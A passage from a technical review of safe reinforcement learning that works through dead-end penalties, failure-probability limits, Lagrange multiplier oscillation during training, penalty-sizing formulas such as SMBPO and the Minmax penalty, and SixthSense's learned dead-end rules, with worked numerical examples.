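| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The agent switches from C to A when the penalty D rises above 20. No value of D makes the agent choose B, because B costs less than A only if D is below 10 and less than C only if D is above 22.5.

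Suppose the designer sets a failure limit of 0.1 instead. C fails too often, and B costs less than A, so B is the best single policy. But the agent can lower its expected cost by choosing at random before it sets out, taking A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. It then fails with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, exactly the limit, at an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

On a graph of cost against failure probability, the mixtures of A and C form a straight line, and B lies above it. A fixed penalty can select only policies on the lower edge of such a graph. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer can't easily check whether the policy they want lies on that edge, because checking requires solving the constrained problem.

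Even after a search finds the right D, the planner can return a policy that breaks the limit. The search ends at 20, where A, C and every mixture of them have the same total of 10, so the planner might return C, which fails five times as often as the limit allows. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen even though the correct multiplier always gives the correct optimal value. The planner still has to work out how to mix the policies that tie.

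The designer can still use the multiplier to work out how much a tighter limit would add to the expected cost. When D is 20, lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.09 adds 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. If the designer thinks reducing the probability of failure by one percentage point isn't worth that increase, the limit is too low.

### Whether to let the agent randomise

An agent that only minimises expected cost never needs to randomise, because a mixture of two policies never has a lower expected cost than the better one. With a limit on the probability of failure, randomising can help. A never fails, so the agent can lower its expected cost by occasionally using C while staying within the limit. Constrained problems often have randomised optimal policies, a result that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues take from a 1999 textbook by Altman.

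Whether a designer should accept this depends on what the limit is for. Suppose a company sends 1,000 parcels and draws a policy separately for each. It loses about 100 parcels with either B or the mixture, but the mixture costs about 1,000 less in total. If the company cares only about how many parcels it loses, it has little reason to insist on B.

If it makes one draw for the whole fleet, however, it has a 20% chance of losing about half of the parcels. Each parcel's failure probability is still 0.1, so the mixture formally satisfies the limit, but the company may not survive such a loss.

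Randomising is harder to defend when each run carries a passenger. Before the draw, every passenger has the same 10% chance of failure as under B, and the average trip costs less. After the draw, one passenger in five is on a trip with a 50% chance of failure, even though the agent has the result of the draw and could still switch to A. If the limit is a promise to each passenger, the designer should require the agent to keep it after the draw too. That rules out the mixture and leaves B, which raises the average cost from 8 to 9.

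### Planning with a failure limit

Otsubo applies a limit on the probability of failure to both earlier ways of counting cost. S3P averages cost over successful runs, while MCMP also includes failed runs up to the point of failure. Otsubo's versions consider every policy within the limit, not only those with the lowest possible failure probability.

An agent may use this allowance to give up on runs that have become expensive. Suppose a first attempt costs 1 and succeeds nine times in ten, and a backup that always works costs another 99. Using the backup after every failed first attempt gives an average cost of 10.9. With a limit of 0.1, an agent that can stay away from the goal never uses the backup, and its average cost falls to 1 under either criterion. The limit thus permits deliberate failures, even though the designer may have meant it to cover only accidents.

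The probability of never reaching the goal depends on an unlimited number of steps, which makes it hard to combine with a total cost. Otsubo therefore replaces it with a discounted sum that adds (1 − γ) × γᵗ for every step t at which the agent is not yet at the goal. The sum is exactly 1 for a run that never reaches the goal. For a run that reaches it after N steps, the sum is 1 − γᴺ, slightly more than the 0 that such a run should count for. The estimate is therefore never lower than the true failure probability, so any policy that keeps the estimate within the limit also keeps the true probability within it.

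The discount factor has to be very close to 1 for this to be useful. With γ at 0.999, a successful run of 16 steps counts as 0.016 of a failure. With γ at 0.99 it counts as 0.15, so a policy that always succeeded in 16 steps would break a limit of 0.05.

**A game against an opponent.** Otsubo finds the best policy by treating the problem as a two-player game. The planner picks a policy for a given target cost, and the opponent compares two scores:

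- the policy's expected cost
- the target cost multiplied by the failure probability and divided by the limit

The opponent gives the scores weights that add up to 1 and tries to maximize the weighted sum. If the planner can keep the sum from exceeding the target, neither score exceeds it, so the policy costs no more than the target and stays within the limit. Under the MCMP version, the lowest target for which the planner can do this is the lowest cost achievable within the limit.

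In the example with three policies, the answer is a target of 8. Policy A then scores 10 on cost and 0 on failure, B scores 9 and 8, and C scores 0 and 40. Only the mixture of A and C scores 8 on both. The opponent's best weights are 0.8 on cost and 0.2 on failure, so a failure counts as 0.2 × (8/0.1)/0.8 = 20 units of cost, the same D as before.

To find the mixture, the planner moves the weights slightly to either side of these values and solves the problem for each, which in the example gives A and C. It then solves another small game to determine how often to use each one. The S3P version takes more work because the planner must track the cost already spent, as under GUBS, and try tighter limits as well as the stated one.

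Otsubo tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a walled square containing two obstacles. The robot moves at constant speed and can turn by up to 60 degrees every 0.1 seconds, with a random error of up to 15 degrees. Any collision is a dead end. The limit on the probability of failure was 0.05, γ was 0.999, and each policy ran for 100,000 episodes.

| Policy | Average cost of successful runs | Collisions with obstacles | Collisions with the wall |
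|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest failure probability, S3P | 19.34 | 9 | 0 |
| Lowest failure probability, MCMP | 19.32 | 12 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.05, S3P | 16.10 | 2,735 | 279 |
| Limit of 0.05, MCMP | 16.11 | 2,764 | 250 |

The cautious policies usually took a long detour around one obstacle. With the limit, the robot more often took a shorter route between that obstacle and the wall. This lowered the cost of a successful run by about 17%, and the robot collided in 3% of its runs. The collision rate stayed well below 5% at least partly because of the cautious estimate. If each unit of cost is one step, the time taken by successful runs used up about 0.016 of the limit.

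The experiment doesn't show whether the policies with the lowest failure probability are too conservative, as Otsubo describes them. Each extra collision saved about 108 units of cost in total. If a unit is one step of 0.1 seconds, the robot had one extra collision for every 11 seconds of travel it saved. Someone who had to repair the robot might prefer the longer route. A limit on the probability of failure gives the agent no reason to fail less often than the limit allows, even when the extra failures save very little.

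In another test, hitting the wall had a running cost of 100 instead of 1. The MCMP robot then avoided the wall completely, but it hit the obstacles 3,083 times, so its overall failure rate barely changed. The S3P robot still hit the wall 264 times, because S3P leaves out the cost of failed runs. The limit counts every collision equally, so a designer who considers some failures worse than others has to give those failures higher costs or set separate limits.

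### Learning the penalty during training

A learner doesn't know its failure probability and has to estimate it from its own runs. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a separate safety cost within a limit. Many of these methods adjust the multiplier after each batch of runs:

new D = max{ 0, D + step size × (measured safety cost − limit) }

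They then update the policy to increase its reward minus D times its safety cost, and repeat.

Policies A, B and C show why a learner using this rule can break the limit during training. Suppose the safety cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the limit is 0.1, the step size is 5, and the learner immediately finds the best policy for each D. It starts with D at 0 and uses C, which fails half the time, so D rises by 5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 2 per batch. The learner therefore uses C for ten batches before D reaches 20. Once D is above 20, the learner switches to A, which never fails, and D falls by 0.5 per batch until C becomes the better policy again.

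From then on, the learner uses C for one batch in five and A for the other four. Its average failure rate is 0.1 and its average cost is 8, as in the optimal mixture. But no single batch uses the optimal policy, and an engineer who stops training at an arbitrary point has a one-in-five chance of deploying C.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that learners of this kind satisfy their limits on average over time, but warn that the latest policy may not satisfy them on its own if training stops. One remedy is to choose at random among all the policies from training, but storing thousands of neural networks is impractical. Their method instead trains a policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and keeps updating the multiplier after deployment. An agent making repeated deliveries with this method would take more risks after a series of successes and fewer after a failure.

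Real learners also take time to respond to a new penalty. In one of the paper's simulations, the multiplier passed the point at which the policy should have changed after about 382,000 runs, but the policy did not change until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, so the eventual correction was larger than necessary. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which learners alternate between breaking the limit and being too cautious.

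Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured how much of training was spent over the limit in two simulated tasks, in which a car pushes an object or drives to a goal. With the standard multiplier rule, PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, was over the limit for 68% of training on one task and 81% on the other. Their improved rule estimates and corrects for disturbances, and tightens the limit gradually instead of enforcing it from the start. It reduced these figures to 42% and 47%. The best combination they tested, which used a different learning algorithm, was still over the limit for 29% and 34% of training.

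These figures matter less in a simulator, where nobody is hurt, than on a real machine, but violations can continue after training. On a simulated swimming robot, policies that Zhang and colleagues trained with their improved rule still broke the limit 12% to 14% of the time, compared with 28% to 38% for an earlier rule that also aims to reduce oscillation.

Sometimes the multiplier can't settle. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes heating controllers that had to keep a building within a temperature range. Some episodes started outside the range, so no policy could meet a limit of zero violations. In all ten training runs, the multiplier rose to its maximum of 100 and the controllers still exceeded the limit. Ramirez and colleagues regard a multiplier that never stops growing as a useful sign that the limit may be impossible to meet.

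Very low limits cause another problem because failures become too rare to measure. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 runs and the agent fails twice that often. About 82% of batches of 100 runs will contain no failures, so D falls after most batches even though the agent is breaking the limit. D then jumps when a failure occurs.

### Limits on average cost

A limit on average safety cost is a limit on the probability of failure only if each failed run has a total safety cost of 1 and every other run has a total of 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) starts from a definition of this kind, in which any unsafe state has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and the limit is zero.

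Many safety costs instead accumulate over a run, for example by 1 for every step in a dangerous area. A limit of 25 on the average total then allows a policy that spends 25 steps there in every run. It also allows one that spends 500 steps there in 5% of runs and none in the rest. If a robot can recover from 25 steps there but not from 500, the first policy never destroys it and the second destroys it in 5% of runs, but both meet the limit.

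Discounting makes the limit even looser. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 200 adds 0.13 to the safety cost, so a limit of 0.01 allows about 7% of runs to fail at that step. Otsubo's estimate errs in the opposite direction because it adds a cost for every step before the agent reaches the goal, instead of adding it at the moment of failure.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that results can be far from the stated limit. Its learners chose how long to wait between control updates, with a limit of 0.01 on expected violations. On a simulated quadrotor drone, the violation rate was 35% for the best version saved during training and 59% for the final version. On a pole-balancing task, the best version had almost no violations, but the final versions often ended their episodes early, a failure "invisible to the expectation-level constraint signal". A method that overrode the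 learner's action whenever it predicted a violation had none, by construction.

A limit on unsafe states may also not ensure that the agent reaches its goal. A car that never leaves its parking space never enters an unsafe state, but it completes no trips. The designer needs either a reward that makes setting out worthwhile or a separate limit on the probability of missing the goal.

A limit on an average, however strict, cannot guarantee that a requirement holds in every run. One approach gives the agent a safety budget, includes the remaining budget in the state, and applies an infinite penalty once the agent exceeds the budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) attributes this design to Sootla and colleagues and notes that it aims to satisfy the constraint with probability 1. When dead ends are unavoidable and the budget allows no failures,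 every policy has an infinite expected cost, as in the Everest example.

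## Sizing the penalty when the agent must learn

A planner can find the penalty threshold by comparing the costs and goal probabilities of different policies. A learner starts without these numbers, but someone still has to choose the penalty D before or during training. If D is below the threshold, the best policy still accepts avoidable failures, and more training only helps the agent find that policy. If D is far above the threshold, the agent may learn much more slowly. Several researchers have looked for formulas that guarantee a large enough penalty from a few facts about the environment, such as the range of possible rewards.

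### How a large penalty slows learning

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of each action's value, the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Q-learning, a standard method, moves this estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. That fraction is called the learning rate.

Suppose a robot can stay where it is, for a reward of 0, or cross a ledge, which earns 10 if it succeeds but ends in a fall one time in 1,000. With the penalty D at 500, crossing is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 500 = 9.49 on average, so an optimal agent crosses. But if the agent has learned this value and then falls, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its estimate to 0.9 × 9.49 − 0.1 × 500, or about −41.5, which makes staying put look better.

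It takes 16 successful crossings to bring the estimate back above zero. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time, and otherwise takes the action that looks best, will try the ledge in only 5% of its decisions, so it needs about 320 decisions to recover from one fall. With D at 50, the fall would have lowered the estimate from 9.94 to 3.95, and the agent would have kept crossing. A lower learning rate makes each fall less disruptive but slows the rest of the agent's learning.

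### When failure follows within a known number of steps

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculate a sufficient penalty for environments without randomness. An engineer labels the unsafe states, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. A state is irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state, as when a car that needs 20 metres to stop is 10 metres from a pedestrian. The engineer doesn't have to label the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing how the car brakes, but does need an upper limit on how long they can take to lead to an unsafe state.

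Call an action unsafe if it makes failure inevitable, and suppose that failure then follows within H steps of taking it. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max per step, and γ is the discount factor. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses w on every step, which is the same as a single dead-end penalty of D = w/(1 − γ) on entry. The derivation compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one:

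1. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn r_max for H steps before it starts losing w per step. Its total is then [r_max × (1 − γ^H) − w × γ^H] / (1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever. Even if it earns only r_min per step, its total is r_min/(1 − γ).
3. The safe action is always better if the first total is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

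w > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With γ at 0.99, H at 10 and rewards between −1 and 0, γ^H is 0.904, so w must exceed 1.106 and D must exceed 110.6. A safe policy loses at most 1 per step, which adds up to at most 100 after discounting. The penalty for a failure ten steps away is discounted to 0.904 × D, so D must exceed 100/0.904. Because nothing is random, each policy fails with probability 0 or 1, so the difference in the denominator of the exchange-rate formula for a fixed penalty is 1.

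(Thomas and colleagues count H from the irrecoverable state, one step after the unsafe action, but use the same formula. Their proof is therefore one step short. With these numbers, the corrected value of w is 1.117.)

The required penalty grows quickly with the time failure can take to occur. With the same rewards and discount factor, D must exceed 273 if H is 100 and about 15,200 if H is 500.

The required penalty also depends on the rewards the agent loses by failing. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 instead of between −1 and 0, w need only exceed 0.106, because an agent that fails also gives up its later rewards. If they lie between 0.9 and 1, the formula gives a negative number, so the agent avoids failure without any penalty. Adding a constant to every step's reward can therefore make an inadequate penalty sufficient or a sufficient one inadequate.

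### Randomness and imperfect models

The formula fails in a random environment, where even the safest action may carry some risk. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in which an action counts as safe if some policy can keep the probability of later failure below p. Any other action must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. The required w then has q × γ^H − p in its denominator.

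With the earlier numbers, w has to exceed 2.24 if p is 0.01 and q is 0.5. If q is only 0.02, w has to exceed 122, because safe and unsafe actions then have similar risks. No penalty satisfies the condition when q × γ^H is no larger than p. Thomas and colleagues remark that q can't exceed p, which would mean that no penalty could ever satisfy it. Their remark is true if some action lies exactly at the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the extension needs a clear gap between the two kinds of action.

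A learner must also use an estimated model of the environment. Thomas and colleagues' main theorem covers an agent whose model predicts a set of possible next states for each action, and which assumes the worst of them will occur. If the set always contains the true next state, the agent is sure to choose a safe action wherever some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ). In states the agent has rarely visited, the set may be so large that no action meets this condition, and the guarantee then does not apply.

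Their practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), repeats four steps:

1. Run one episode and store the results.
2. Retrain several neural networks that predict the next state and reward.
3. Recalculate w from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
4. Simulate runs of H steps with these networks, starting from states the agent has really visited, and train the policy on both real and simulated data.

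The agent can therefore learn from a fall that happened only in its model. Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots. A one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid had to avoid falling, and a running "cheetah" had to keep its head off the ground. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the reward did not already discourage falling. The discount factor was 0.99, and H was 10 because that worked slightly better than 5.

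Averaged over five runs, SMBPO earned rewards similar to or higher than those of four existing safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the violations. With w set to zero, it learned about as efficiently but had more violations. Among values of w fixed by hand, larger ones led to substantially fewer violations but slower improvement in reward.

SMBPO did not eliminate violations, and the theorem does not cover the tested version, which averages its networks' predictions instead of assuming the worst case. Assuming the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. The true H for these robots was also unknown.

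### A bound from the number of states

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that does not need H. Their agent decides, moment by moment, whether an experimental controller or a trusted backup should steer a vehicle. Rewards are never negative, and the environment has n states and no randomness. A policy that assigns a fixed action to each state must repeat itself once it returns to a state, so if it ever fails, it does so in fewer than n steps. The total reward can't exceed r_max/(1 − γ), so a penalty of

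D = r_max / (γⁿ × (1 − γ))

makes the total negative for every policy that fails. A safe policy scores at least zero. The designer therefore also learns something from a negative best score, namely that no safe policy exists.

In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum number of steps in an episode. With 400 steps, a discount factor of 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step, the formula gives a penalty of about 1,485. The penalty is much larger in random environments because it has to be divided by the probability of the least likely path of n steps, which they bound using the smallest transition probability in the model. With 20 states and a smallest probability of 0.1, that could multiply the penalty by 10²⁰. A computer that stores about seven significant digits would lose a reward of 1 when adding it to a number that large.

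The trained policies had no violations in the reported tests, including tests from starting positions outside the training set. But Miller and colleagues evaluated the policy after each round of training and picked the best performer among the safe ones, so other policies trained with this penalty may have been unsafe. In two of the five scenarios, an existing method used the experimental controller more than the trained policy did, so the trained policy was safe but not optimal.

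### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a formula for random environments without discounting. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible from every starting state. That allows for unavoidable failures. Their "Minmax penalty" depends on three quantities:

- the reward range, r_max − r_min
- the diameter, N: the highest expected number of steps before a run ends, at the goal or in an unsafe state, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end
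- the controllability, Δ: the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely, measured for each pair of policies at the state where that pair differs most

The penalty is

D = (r_max − r_min) × N/Δ

or the ordinary cost of the worst step, if that is larger. The argument that a higher penalty is sufficient follows Kolobov's proof that every finite problem has a threshold. With rewards between −1 and 0, an unsafe policy can save at most N compared with a safe one, and it fails more often by at least Δ in the state where the two differ most, so any D above N/Δ is enough.

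The definition of controllability needs a correction for this to work. Two different routes that are equally safe have a difference of zero, which would make Δ zero and the penalty infinite. Nangue Tasse and colleagues leave out such pairs in their example without changing the definition. Kolobov's version avoids the problem by taking the smallest nonzero difference.

### The chain-walk example

Their example has a start, a pit, a goal and a corridor state between the start and the goal. At the start, one action heads for the corridor and the other for the pit, but each goes the wrong way with probability e. In the corridor, every step reaches the goal with probability 1 − e and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the pit costs D, and every other step costs 1.

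If e is zero, reaching the goal takes two steps and costs 2, while walking into the pit costs D, so the agent chooses the goal only if the penalty D is above 2. The diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the Minmax penalty is also 2.

With e at 0.25, the agent spends an average of 1/0.75 = 1.33 steps in the corridor once it gets there. The expected costs are:

- heading for the goal: 0.75 × (1 + 1.33) + 0.25 × D = 1.75 + 0.25 × D
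- heading for the pit: 0.25 × (1 + 1.33) + 0.75 × D = 0.58 + 0.75 × D

These are equal when D is 2.33, so any higher penalty makes the safer action optimal. The Minmax formula gives a penalty of 4, because the longest expected run is still 2 steps but the controllability has fallen to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In general, for e below one half, the threshold is (2 − e)/(1 − e) and the Minmax penalty is 2/(1 − 2e).

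| Probability e of going the wrong way | Penalty threshold | Minmax penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 2.96 | 100 |

As e approaches one half, the two actions become almost equally likely to fail, and their costs also become almost equal. The threshold is the difference in cost divided by the difference in the chance of failure. Because both differences shrink together, it stays below 3. The Minmax formula instead divides the largest conceivable difference in cost by the smallest difference in the chance of failure, so its result grows without limit.

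### Is every smaller penalty unsafe?

In the second half of their theorem, Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any penalty below the Minmax value makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the other rewards are. The chain-walk is a counterexample. When e is 0.25 and D is 3, heading for the goal costs 2.5 and heading for the pit costs 2.83, so the optimal policy is safe although the penalty is below 4.

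When the safe route is also the cheapest, the agent may need no penalty. Suppose it can step straight to the goal at a cost of 1, or enter a one-way corridor that reaches a pit on the fifth step. Even if falling into the pit costs nothing, the corridor costs 4, so the agent goes to the goal. The Minmax penalty here is 5, although none is needed.

In the chain-walk with e at 0.25, the least favourable costs between 0 and 1 raise the threshold only to 2.83, which is below the Minmax value. So a weaker claim, that for every penalty below the Minmax value *some* set of rewards within the same range makes an unsafe policy optimal, is also false for the chain-walk. If it were true, the formula would be the right choice for a designer who doesn't know the task in advance.

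The overestimate can be very large because the diameter covers every policy that eventually ends, including absurd ones. Suppose a corridor of ten cells has a wall at one end and an exit at the other, and each step goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. An agent that heads for the exit needs about 19 steps on average. One that always heads for the wall still gets out eventually by slipping, but it needs about 177,000 steps on average. A designer using the formula would therefore have to set D at 177,000 or more.

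Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) later revised their claim in a poster also titled *ROSARL*, redefining the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task's rewards. Diameter and controllability now give only a lower and an upper bound on this penalty. The researchers also state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do so efficiently in every large problem.

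### Estimating the penalty from the value function

Calculating the diameter and controllability requires information about every policy, which a learner doesn't have. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use the agent's own value function, its estimate V(s) of the total reward still to come from each state s. After every step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
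2. It updates the lowest and highest state values estimated so far, V_min and V_max.
3. If the agent has just entered an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with −(V_max − V_min), or with the lowest reward seen if that is worse.
4. It passes the result to an ordinary learning algorithm.

The method uses V_max − V_min in place of the reward range times the diameter, and treats controllability as 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect randomness to correct this gradually, because each accidental failure lowers the agent's value estimates, which raises the penalty for the next failure.

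The substitution can make the penalty too small, as it does in the chain-walk with e at zero. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at 0 and receives a penalty of 1 for entering the pit. Since it can always end the run with that penalty, no state's value ever falls below −1. V_max is 0, so the penalty stays at 1, half of what is needed, and the agent learns to walk into the pit. The safe route's cost of 2 doesn't affect the penalty, because a state's value reflects only the action that currently looks best. With e at 0.25, the estimated penalty rises towards the threshold of 2.33 but passes it only if errors in the estimates push it over.

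A reward for reaching the goal can prevent this. It raises V_max, which raises the penalty, and it also makes the safe route more attractive. All experiments in the 2023 paper include such a reward.

### Tests in simulated environments

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first used a small grid in which an agent starts next to lava and has to walk around a wall to reach its goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. A random action replaced the chosen one with probability 0.25 (the slip probability). The agent trained with Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 70 runs.

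They compared the learned penalty with fixed penalties between 0 and 5. With small fixed penalties, the agent ended many episodes in the lava, and with large ones, learning took longer to converge. The learned penalty balanced failure rate and learning time well. When they varied the slip probability from 0 to 0.5, the algorithm learned a larger penalty at higher slip probabilities. The failure rate rose too, because an agent that starts beside the lava can't avoid every slip.

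The harder tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues modified one in which a robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding obstacles, so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They added their penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with plain TRPO, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and Constrained Policy Optimisation (CPO). The last two are constrained methods, and both had a safety cost limit of zero. They trained each method ten times, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

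All three alternatives earned high rewards but still failed relatively often, even after training. Their episodes were short, which suggests that the robots took risky direct routes and collided. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but lowered total reward. In a simpler task with one large obstacle, it also kept failures low when random actions sometimes replaced the robot's own.

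These results support the algorithm more than the theory behind it. Plain TRPO had a penalty of only 1 for a collision, so part of its disadvantage may come from too small a penalty. The constrained methods are a better test, since a limit of zero requires them to avoid every collision, and they still collided more often. Part of the lower reward may be unavoidable, because the task rewards the robot for moving towards the goal and a detour delays those rewards.

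### Optimal policies and half-trained agents

All of these bounds concern optimal policies, but an agent in training doesn't have one yet and has to explore. The penalty doesn't affect the actions it takes at random. In the chain-walk with e at zero, an agent that acts at random 10% of the time will choose the pit in at least 5% of episodes. Over 10,000 episodes that is about 500 falls, whether D is 3 or 3 million. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-support Q-learning* that most safe-learning methods use constraints or penalties but still let the agent visit unsafe states during training. Their method instead collects training data with a policy that takes only actions known to keep the agent within a safe set, which assumes that someone can supply such a policy.

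Approximate values can lead the agent to choose the wrong action even after exploration ends. In the chain-walk with e at 0.25 and D at 3, just above the threshold, the two actions differ in cost by only 0.33, so errors of 0.2 in opposite directions are enough to make the wrong one look better. Raising D to 10 widens the difference to 3.83. But a much larger penalty also makes the values harder to learn, because each accidental fall moves the estimates further, as on the ledge, and the errors grow with D.

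Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may also refuse to move. Suppose a completed trip is worth 10, a crash costs 500 and staying parked earns nothing. A fully trained driver that crashes once in 1,000 trips should set out, but a half-trained one that crashes in 20% of trips would average −92 per trip, so it stays parked and may never improve. Their remedy is to start with a smaller penalty, which leads to more crashes early on.

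Nangue Tasse and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that a policy that never ends has an unlimited cost. Their robot tasks violate that assumption, because episodes stop after 1,000 steps and the robot can wait out the episode without colliding. They report in a 2024 poster that agents still solve the task "when doing so does not compromise safety". A designer should therefore check how often the agent reaches its goal as well as how often it fails.

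In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe a "safety paradox" in which a safer policy produces fewer examples of violations, so the agent's estimate of which states are safe becomes less accurate, and the policy may become less safe again. The same shortage of failures makes very low failure limits hard to enforce. Raising the penalty doesn't help when the data contain no failures, because the penalty is never applied.

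### Penalty sizing in 2025 and 2026

In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), the group behind the Minmax penalty, use essentially the same rule as in 2023. They set the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values. They emphasise that the rule works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune, and they report that it learns safe policies in complex simulated control tasks. This makes it more practical than guessing D. However, the penalty is still not guaranteed to exceed the threshold in problems like the chain-walk, where failing early keeps every estimated value close to zero.

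*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a large penalty that the agent never has to incur. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a loss of L is also possible. Once it has earned high rewards for a long time, it has little to gain from an untried scheme and might lose a lot. Suppose it averages 0.95 per step and believes a new scheme has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing it 100. The expected loss of 0.1 outweighs the most it could gain in one step, 0.05. When the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed level, a trusted mentor takes over. The approach requires this mentor but no list of unsafe states.

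Other recent work tries to make agents safer before they have learned the penalty. *SafeMPO* (Mattick et al., 2026) focuses on early training, when the policy hasn't yet learned where the limits are. Each update first finds an improved set of actions that is guaranteed to be closer to satisfying the constraints, then trains the neural network to copy it. *SPiDR* is for agents that train in a simulator, where failures are harmless, and then act in the real world. It varies the simulator's physics during training and tightens the safety constraints to allow for the difference between simulation and reality.

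Instead of relying on a penalty, some researchers use a filter that blocks dangerous actions before the agent can take them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports zero violations during training on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with final performance at least as good as without the filter. It recommends the filter that blocks the fewest actions while keeping the agent safe. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives formal safety guarantees throughout training. It uses value iteration to calculate the risk of each action, then restricts the agent's choices accordingly. Value iteration needs the transition probabilities, at least for whatever affects safety, and a learner usually doesn't know them.

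## Recognising a dead end before entering it

A drone whose battery is too low to reach a charger is in a dead end, because no policy can save it, but it may fly normally for another ten minutes before it crashes. If the designer has labelled only the crash as a failure, the penalty comes ten minutes after the mistake. A planner that recognises the low battery as a dead end can avoid planning those ten minutes, and a learner that recognises the dead end before entering it can turn back in time.

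### Rules that planners learn

Deciding whether a state has any route to the goal is PSPACE-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every large problem. *Discovering hidden structure in factored MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) describes two ways planners dealt with this. Some used quick heuristics, which miss many dead ends. Others ignored the probabilities and ran a full planner from each new state, which is reliable but slow.

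Kolobov and colleagues' method, SixthSense, relies on the fact that many dead ends have the same cause. A Mars rover that has flipped upside down can't reach its goal, whatever its location and whichever way its wheels point, so the rule "upside down" identifies millions of dead ends. The researchers call such a rule a nogood, meaning a set of facts such that any state in which they all hold is a dead end.

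SixthSense learns these rules, called nogoods, from dead ends the planner has already reached and from conditions under which success is possible. In the paper's running example, a gremlin wants to break an aeroplane and stay alive. It can succeed if it is alive and has a hammer, or if it is just alive, since it can then pick up the hammer. A nogood must contradict every such condition, so "not alive" is a nogood, but "no hammer" isn't because it contradicts only the first.

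The algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect about 100 conditions for success by running a fast planner that ignores probabilities and working backwards through its plans.
2. Once the main planner has met at least ten dead ends, build a candidate rule. Go through the conditions and, for each one that the rule doesn't yet contradict, add a fact that does, favouring facts that are common among the known dead ends.
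3. Test the candidate with an optimistic check that overlooks some obstacles. If even this check finds no route to the goal, the rule is correct.
4. Remove any facts the rule doesn't need, so that it covers as many states as possible.

SixthSense never labels a state a dead end when the goal can still be reached, because its optimistic check finds a route whenever one exists. But it can miss dead ends, because the check may also find a route where none exists and so reject a correct rule. It can also miss rules that each cover only a few dead ends. In Exploding Blocks World, for example, exploded blocks can't be moved, so a misplaced block is stuck if any block above it has exploded. SixthSense would need a separate rule for each arrangement of blocks, and each rule would cover too few dead ends for it to find.

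On the largest competition problems, SixthSense reduced memory use by up to 90% and planning time by 30% or more. It also let a planner solve some problems that had exceeded the 2-gigabyte memory limit. On one hard problem with exploding blocks, 15 rules identified 77% of the nearly 80,000 dead ends that a planner found in 12 hours. With these rules, the planner took about 5.5 hours to find a policy as good as the one it had found in 12 hours without them.

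### What false alarms and misses do to the policy

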